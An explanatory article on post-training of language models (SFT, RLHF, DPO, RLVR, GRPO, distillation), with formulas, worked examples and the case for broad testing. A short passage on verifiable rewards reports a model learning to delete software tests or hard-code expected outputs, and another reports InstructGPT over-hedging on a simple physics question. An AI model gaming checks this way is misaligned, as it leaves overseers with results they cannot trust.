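# How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF turn language models into general assistants, and why such assistants need broad testing

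## What a base model lacks and what counts as generalising

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants built on such models. A person types a request in ordinary words, and the same system can draft a letter, summarise a report, write code or give advice about a lease. Developers make an assistant in two broad stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, fits the model to an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a usable assistant. Its two classic methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training examples cover only a small part of what people later ask for, yet the assistant can usually handle much of the rest. Researchers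 have spent several years studying why this happens, how far it goes, and what it means for testing.

### What a base model does with a request

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. During pretraining, software runs the model on many passages and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Most of the passages come from the web. For example, Dolma, an openly published training set of three trillion tokens, takes 85.3% of its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually add code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia.

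A prompt is the text a user supplies for the model to continue. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end token or the text fills the available space. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as needing an answer, so the output depends on what tends to follow similar text.

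In January 2022 Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the consequence with GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. Kahn reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) that GPT-3, when prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well respond with requests to explain climate change and the big bang to a six-year-old. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike's explanation was that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were on a random webpage. Such a line could easily belong to a list of exercises, so GPT-3 continues with the next items. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) likewise explains that base models can follow a question with more questions because training text may contain lists of them. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that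 OpenAI had post-trained, responded to the moon prompt with a sentence about people who flew there and took pictures.

Leike was describing what GPT-3 might do, but OpenAI also published real outputs of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows GPT-3 being asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story requests in French, none of which mentioned a frog. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The prompts were chosen to make a point, but the outputs were not selected. The paper also reports that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the model could often do the task, but not reliably.

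Larger base models do the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 Meta model, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

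A base model can also answer incorrectly for a reason that has little to do with ignorance. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that pretraining rewards plausible text and that correct answers are a by-product. Their example is a textbook that gives a wrong answer on purpose and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may respond to a multiple-choice question with "C" and an explanation of why C is incorrect, which is plausible text but not a useful answer. They found such passages in a real pretraining corpus, including a demonstration of a common mistake about supply and demand.

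If knowledge were the main thing missing, base models should do badly even under generous conditions, and large ones do not. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared 16 models, half of them base models and half their instruction-tuned versions (instruction tuning is SFT on instructions and responses that cover many tasks). Each model had 20 attempts at a problem, and one correct attempt was enough. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 solved 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%; for Llama 3 70B the figures were 51.7% and 44.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 went slightly the other way. On a standard mathematics test, tuning helped small models a great deal, taking one 3-billion-parameter Llama from 29.0% to 67.2%, and large ones much less. (The MedCalc scores of two different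 3-billion-parameter base models coincide in six of seven categories, which looks like a clerical slip, so the large models are the safer guide there.)

This comparison shows that much of the ability is already present in a large base model, but it does not show that tuning does harm. The base models ran with a sampling method that starts each attempt from a different likely first token, while the tuned models ran with ordinary repeated sampling. Scores on one of the mathematics tests also moved by several points when the researchers changed the grading program. Unlike the grader, someone with a real problem sees one answer, or at best 20 answers without knowing which is right.

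Developers of base models released since GPT-3 may have trained them partly on the outputs of other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) could not rule this out for Llama or Mistral. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often various base models attempt to answer a question at all. Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when the question was placed in a suitable template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, and the paper therefore calls it "nearly pure". Some recent base models are probably already partway to being assistants before post-training starts, so comparing such a model with its post-trained version may understate the effect of post-training.

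### From one model per task to one model for everything

Before GPT-3, researchers mostly fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model for each task, such as classifying film reviews or answering questions about a passage, so the model never had to work out what the task was. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, put the data needed at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. A dataset that large is hard to collect for some tasks, such as critiquing a short story. The paper also warned that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, and its benchmark score then exaggerates how well it does the underlying task.

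They instead left the parameters alone and put the task into the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example before the case to be solved, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. If the examples pair English sentences with French ones, the most likely continuation of a final English sentence is its French translation, so the model can translate just by predicting text. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. With the same parameters, it also did arithmetic, unscrambled words and wrote news articles.

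This meant that developers no longer needed a dataset for each task, but users now needed a good prompt, and finding one took effort even for experts. To compare GPT-3 fairly with InstructGPT, two members of Ouyang's team each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they used the best one as a baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took prompting as the simplest starting point for a general text assistant, and found that the benefit of such modest measures grew with model size.

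People mostly bring an assistant practical tasks, meaning work they want done for their own purposes, such as drafting, summarising, coding or advising. Such tasks seldom come with labelled examples, and many have no single right answer. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues sorted a set of prompts from OpenAI's customers and classed 45.6% as requests to generate text and 11.2% as brainstorming. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic test sets because a program can mark them, made up about 18%. The sample came from early customers around 2021, many of them from OpenAI's own networks, and the mix has surely changed, but the mismatch between what is easy to mark and what people want has remained a problem for evaluation.

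Post-training changes the model itself so that it answers a bare request. In SFT, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model further on them, so it learns to continue a request with a response. In RLHF, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Both methods remain in use, though Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of post-training among several, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether an answer is correct.

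### Five things "generalises" can mean

Nobody can write examples for every request, so the value of this training depends on how far its effects reach beyond the examples. Researchers call this generalisation, but they use the word for quite different things. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) sorted more than 600 experiments on language systems and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like or how to test for it. Five senses of the word matter for assistants, and they partly overlap with the categories in that review.

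The most modest kind of generalisation is to new inputs of a known task. A researcher splits one dataset at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. This was the standard test for decades, and systems became very good at it. Scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 to over 90 within a year of its release in 2018. But models could still get high scores by using shortcuts. In some datasets about whether one sentence contradicts another, models could predict the label from only one of the two sentences, because the people who wrote the contradictions had used so many negations. A stricter version of the test alters the inputs. Munjal and colleagues found that the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on a set of mathematics problems but 76.3% on variants that break the familiar solution pattern, although the variants may also just be harder.

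Generalising to new tasks is more demanding. To test for it, researchers train a model on some kinds of task, such as translation and summarising, and test it on a held-out task, a kind that the training data did not contain. Hupkes and colleagues caution that in nearly all such work, researchers can control the fine-tuning data but rarely know what was in the pretraining text, so a task that is new to the fine-tuning may have appeared in pretraining.

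In a third sense, generalising means doing the same task on different material, such as summarising medical notes after tuning on news, or working in Japanese after tuning in English. InstructGPT managed this only partly. Its training prompts were over 96% English, and it could follow instructions in other languages, but it often responded in English. Ouyang's team looked at examples of this but did not count how often it happened.

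Generalising can also mean suiting the preferences of people who had no part in the training. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers for InstructGPT. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A model might generalise well to new tasks but not to new people's preferences. For example, it might summarise any text competently but to the taste of one small group.

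The last sense of generalisation matches none of the types that Hupkes and colleagues list. Here, training one kind of behaviour also changes another kind that no training example addressed. This can be welcome, as when a model that has learned to admit gaps in its knowledge also becomes more candid about its own mistakes. It can also be a nuisance. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to favour hedged answers.

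Generalising in one sense is weak evidence of generalising in another. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions carried over to French, but when asked in English why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories. Its developers attributed this to having too few training prompts with false premises. The claim that a model "generalises" therefore means very little unless we know what was new in the test.

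### The two claims

The first claim to examine is that SFT and RLHF are what make general models usable on prompted tasks. This is compatible with nearly all of a model's knowledge coming from pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The claim would be doubtful if a base model with a well-made prompt worked just as well for people, or if the improvement were limited to the kinds of request in the training data.

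The second claim is that such a model therefore needs broad evaluation, meaning tests of one model on many tasks, conditions and qualities, including ones it was not trained for. The case for this depends on post-training carrying over to tasks it did not cover, but unevenly. If it carried over evenly to everything, a few tests would stand in for the rest, and a company that uses an assistant for one job might reasonably test it on that job alone. There is some sign of this pattern in whole systems. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's International AI Safety Report found that improvements increasingly came from post-training, while models that excelled in complex settings could still fail at counting objects.

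The evidence on the two claims comes from theory, experiments on held-out tasks, human judgements of answers, ablations (experiments that remove or shrink one part of the training to see what it contributed), direct comparisons of training methods, and observation of assistants in public use.

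## How the training works, step by step

Most of today's assistants are trained with methods based on the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first used SFT to train GPT-3 on contractors' answers, then trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of model outputs, and finally trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores. Developers have since replaced most parts of this method, usually because they were expensive or unreliable.

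### What the contractors supplied

Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts written as instructions, which GPT-3's customers seldom sent, so they asked their contractors to write most of the first ones. Some were tasks the contractors made up, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. An early model trained on this material went online in 2021, and most of the later prompts came from what customers typed into its test page.

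| Stage | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the team made several training prompts from one instruction by swapping the worked examples. The written answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

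For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a ranking. While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned the preferences that these contractors expressed while following the training instructions.

### Supervised fine-tuning

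A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, start their account of post-training from this product, which in full is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

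Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_1 to y_T are those tokens in order. The symbol π_θ means the probability that the model gives when its parameters have the values θ. SFT takes an answer that someone has supplied and adjusts θ to make that answer more probable. It does so by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the target:

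$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The answer's token at position t is y_t, and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. All logarithms here are natural. The correct next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

Pretraining computes the loss on every token of a passage, while SFT usually computes it only on the response tokens. The prompt is still part of the input, but the model isn't trained to write users' questions. The response normally includes a special end-of-response token, so the model also learns when to stop, which base models do badly.

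Developers also wrap each example in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. When a user types a request, the software adds the same tokens and ends with the one that opens the assistant's turn. Because the model has been trained on thousands of examples in this layout, the most likely continuation is a reply, whereas without the template it might continue the same words as a list. Special tokens can also trigger other tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes one that makes the model write search queries for the user's prompt and another that makes it write a title for the conversation.

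A weakness of SFT is that its loss rewards matching one particular answer word for word, although many other answers may be just as good. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran through the SFT data 16 times. The loss on examples kept out of training began to rise after the first pass, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving. Because the loss was a poor guide to what people liked, it made sense to train on their preferences directly.

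### The reward model

Ranking answers yields many comparisons for each prompt. Four answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The model turns two rewards into a predicted preference:

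$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The answer that the contractor chose is y_w, and y_l is the one the contractor ranked lower. The function σ converts any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and training averages it over all the pairs from a prompt.

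Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.69 that a contractor will prefer the first answer. If the contractor prefers it, the loss is about 0.37. If the contractor prefers the other answer, the loss is about 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually into the opposite order.

This formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. Before the next stage, OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

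### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the software picks a customer prompt, the assistant writes a complete answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that answers like the good ones become more likely. The training is on-policy, since the answers come from the model that is being trained. The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[ \log \pi_\theta(z) \right]$$

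The symbol 𝔼 means an average. The first average is over prompts x and the assistant's own answers y. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the optional last term, z is a passage from the pretraining data D, and γ sets the term's weight.

The reward model only approximates what people prefer, and an assistant trained hard enough against it will learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits this by lowering the reward as the assistant moves away from the starting model. Suppose an answer has a reward of 1.2, and the assistant is now about 55 times as likely to write it as it was after SFT. The log of that ratio is about 4. The penalty is β times this log, so a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.2 and lowers the reward to 1.0. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, the reward would be 1.12. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler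 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is the average of this log ratio over the assistant's answers.

OpenAI added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, a drop called an alignment tax. It set γ, the weight on this term, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, instead worked less well.

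OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the model towards the goal defined by the formula. PPO uses another network, the value model, to predict the reward. If an answer earns more than predicted, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and if it earns less, PPO makes them less probable. OpenAI set a limit of 20% on each update, so that changing a token's probability by more than that in one step brought no further benefit. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers in batches of 512, and each prompt came up about eight times.

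Lambert notes that this is very different from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions and each changes its situation. Here, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and a single score covers every token, so the reward doesn't identify which sentences were good. The algorithm also needs four networks at once: the assistant, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the value model. Most later methods remove at least one of them.

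### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It relies on a mathematical fact about the objective above. Without the pretraining term, the best possible assistant π* has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

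The best assistant takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the assistant:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible answer. But the preference formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO therefore puts the assistant's own log ratios into the reward model's loss:

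$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and lowered that of the other by 5, the implied rewards are 0.3 and −0.5. The difference is 0.8, which gives the same loss of 0.37 as before.

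DPO needs only a file of ranked answers and two copies of the model. Zhao and colleagues classify its usual form as off-policy, because the answers come from a fixed collection and the model gets no feedback on what it would currently write. Lambert calls methods such as DPO far simpler than reinforcement learning, but says reinforcement learning still gets better results in practice, for reasons he finds hard to quantify.

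### Feedback from AI models

DPO still needs someone to rank the answers. With AI feedback, a language model does this. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges answers against them. *Training Pipeline*, a set of course notes from Calvin University, says this avoids the need for human labels on each response, but warns that the trained model inherits the rating model's biases. Anthropic's original 2022 experiments used the principles only for harmlessness and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

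*DeepSeek-V4* replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs one number, with a generative one that evaluates answers using written scoring criteria. The assistant itself acts as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The paper argues that a judge that can reason needs few human annotations. However, the model's misconceptions could then affect both the answer and the grade, and the paper includes no experiment that isolates this risk.

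### Rewards from a program

In RLVR, a program checks the result, so training doesn't require preference judgments. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Developers often combine RLVR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also removes PPO's value model. The assistant writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the predicted reward. For answer i with reward r_i, the signal is

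$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A_i is called the advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the rewards do not differ and the group supplies no signal (developers set the advantage to zero in this case). The method therefore learns most from problems that the model solves some of the time.

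A program checks only what its author thought to check. Calvin University gives the example of a model that is rewarded for passing software tests and learns to delete the tests or write the expected outputs directly into the code. RLVR also helps little with tasks that have no correct answer to compare with, such as writing a condolence letter or giving advice about a lease, so it can supplement preference-based methods but not fully replace them.

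### Learning from specialist models

Separate rounds of reinforcement learning can produce one model that is very good at mathematics and another at programming, but users want a single assistant. One way to combine them is to collect the specialist models' answers and use them for SFT. The new model is then trained only on text that the specialists wrote. If it later makes a mistake that they would not have made, it has to continue from a situation that its training did not cover.

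On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the new model, the student, write the answers. A specialist, the teacher, reads each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token at each point. Training then reduces the distance between the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

Here v runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, π_θ is the student, and π_E is the teacher, or expert, for that kind of prompt. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the student has written so far. The student's answers change as it trains, which *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes as the main difference from SFT on a fixed set of teacher outputs.

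The feedback is also much more detailed than a reward, because every token gets its own correction, whereas PPO and GRPO usually have one score for the whole answer. A simpler version of the method scores only the token the student chose, using the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 considered this version too unstable and compared the full probability distributions instead, which took considerable engineering work.

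Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested the method with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level, on-policy distillation scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of all three subjects scored 0.88, SFT on the specialists' answers scored 0.82, and reinforcement learning on one subject after another scored 0.78. Averaging the specialists' parameters scored 0.33.

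Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is modest, and on one of the two mathematics tests the mixed run scored higher, with 52.7% to distillation's 51.5%. Distillation came close to the specialists' level with about 25,000 to 30,000 samples each in instruction following and software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for the mixed run. But the specialists had to go through reinforcement learning first, which reduces the total saving. The same team, based mainly at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, which scored higher than its teachers on five of seven tests.

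### How the pipeline grew

Developers first extended the 2022 pipeline by repeating the cycle. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, for example, went through several rounds of RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*).

Llama 3, released in 2024, went through six rounds of fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model picked the best for SFT, and the model was then trained with DPO. The reward model only filtered answers, and there was no reinforcement learning on fresh ones, so the individual steps were simpler even though the pipeline had grown longer.

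Lambert helped build Tülu 3, an open model from the same year. Like InstructGPT, it was trained in three stages, but on far more data. Lambert estimates that the first stage used about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other language models, and the second used about a million preference pairs. The third stage was RLVR, a name the project coined, on about 10,000 prompts. At that point RLVR was a small finishing step for skills such as mathematics.

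DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the main stage in January 2025. The developers first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT. They filtered more than 100,000 of its reasoning samples and used them for SFT on a fresh copy of the base model. They then ran large-scale RLVR on reasoning problems until scores stopped rising. The resulting model wrote material for another round of SFT with about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. SFT had been the source of good answers in 2022, but now it largely taught models behaviour that had first emerged through reinforcement learning.

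In 2026, developers began dividing the training among specialist models. MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the pattern in January, with general SFT followed by the training of separate specialists, which are then combined into one model through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4 distills more than ten teachers this way, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning that finished its predecessor's training. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding work at several levels of reasoning effort, and Lambert counts nine specialists behind that model.

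Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the shift. Reinforcement learning became expensive, and running it on many subjects at once eventually improves some abilities but weakens others. Specialists are cheap to train, and separate teams can work on them in parallel. Researchers had also gained more experience with on-policy distillation. The practice is common but not universal. For MAI-Thinking-1, a 2026 model, Microsoft also started from specialists but combined them through SFT on their written reasoning and finished with more reinforcement learning.

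### Computing and the remaining human share

InstructGPT's post-training took far less compute than pretraining. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day).

The proportions have since reversed, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are projections or estimates, and neither company has published data that could confirm them. Lambert (2026) reproduces the estimate from the news site OfficeChai in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language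 Model Post-Training*.

Other evidence supports the trend more than the exact numbers. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, and that post-training therefore drove 18 months of improvement, though this report comes from the same firm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. Post-training can therefore hardly have exceeded half of OpenAI's computing that year. A figure of 55% in late 2026 would require a further shift away from serving users, or a much higher share at Anthropic.

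Much of the increase comes from the length of the tasks. In one day of a Microsoft training run that Lambert cites, the median attempt at an instruction-following task took two minutes and one turn, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task. A large share of computing can therefore go to a small number of long programming tasks, so one can infer little from the 55% about what share of the training examples resembles an ordinary request.

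In the RLHF of 2022, people compared answers and a reward model learned from their comparisons. This kind of human feedback is now a small part of post-training in the open models whose developers describe their methods. DeepSeek-V4 uses no conventional reward model and few human annotations, and Tülu 3's SFT data was already mostly machine-written in 2024. The companies behind the leading closed models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot say what share of their post-training it makes up.

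Human data can be a small share of the training data but a large share of the cost. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimated from 2024 figures that high-quality human data for post-training cost more than the marginal computing. Some of this work has since shifted to building reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and receives a score. Epoch AI names Mercor, Surge and other established data suppliers among the companies that build them. The people who design these tasks and decide what counts as success still shape the assistant, even if they never compare two of its answers.

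## What theory predicts about the spread of fine-tuning

DPO is based on a formula for the best possible assistant, given a starting model and a reward. The formula also describes the model RLHF would produce if training ran to completion. It is little help in predicting how that model would respond to requests left out of training, so researchers have added a second idea, that a base model is a mixture of many kinds of writer.

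### Where the KL penalty leads

Take a single prompt and leave out the optional pretraining term. Reinforcement learning then looks for the answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The reward r is the same number as β log e^{r/β}, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

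The terms under the fraction bar need not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities, π*:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. DPO relies on this formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

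Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If β is 0.5, the multipliers e^{r/β} are 1, about 7.4 and about 403. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.90, 0.67 and 4.03. Dividing these by their sum, 5.60, gives new probabilities of about 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72.

| Reward | Before training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
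|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.72 | over 0.999 |

An answer that the model gave once in a hundred attempts becomes its usual answer at a β of 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on whether the score is correct, so if the reward model gave the third answer a 3 by mistake, that answer would still end up with a probability of 0.72.

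In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities and e^{r/β} serves as the evidence. For example, let β be 1 and let the reward be the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The optimal model then writes what the starting model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Running the starting model repeatedly and discarding each output with the probability that it is offensive would give the same result without training.

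Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that the model succeeds more by matching a target distribution than by maximising reward.

### New abilities and real training

An answer that starts with zero probability stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. In practice, language models give every token some probability, however small, so the formula rules out very little. An answer that starts at 10⁻²⁰ could become as likely as a common one if its reward were higher by about 46 times β. But reinforcement learning trains only on answers the model has written. InstructGPT's run used 256,000 answers, so one this rare would almost certainly never have come up.

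Reinforcement learning can still produce something new gradually. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will get all ten right once in ten billion attempts on average. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate for each step to 80%, and the model would then complete the whole solution about 11% of the time. SFT is even less limited, because it can train the model directly on an answer the model would never have produced.

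The evidence is mixed on whether post-training creates abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They call the question "very poorly understood".

Real training also stops well short of the optimum. At the optimum, with OpenAI's β of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's odds over another by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the assistant would give almost the same answer to a prompt every time. The length of training may therefore matter as much as β. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where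 it started.

Korbak and colleagues add that there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces the ideal distribution. Their account also does not explain Anthropic's finding that reward in RLHF rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

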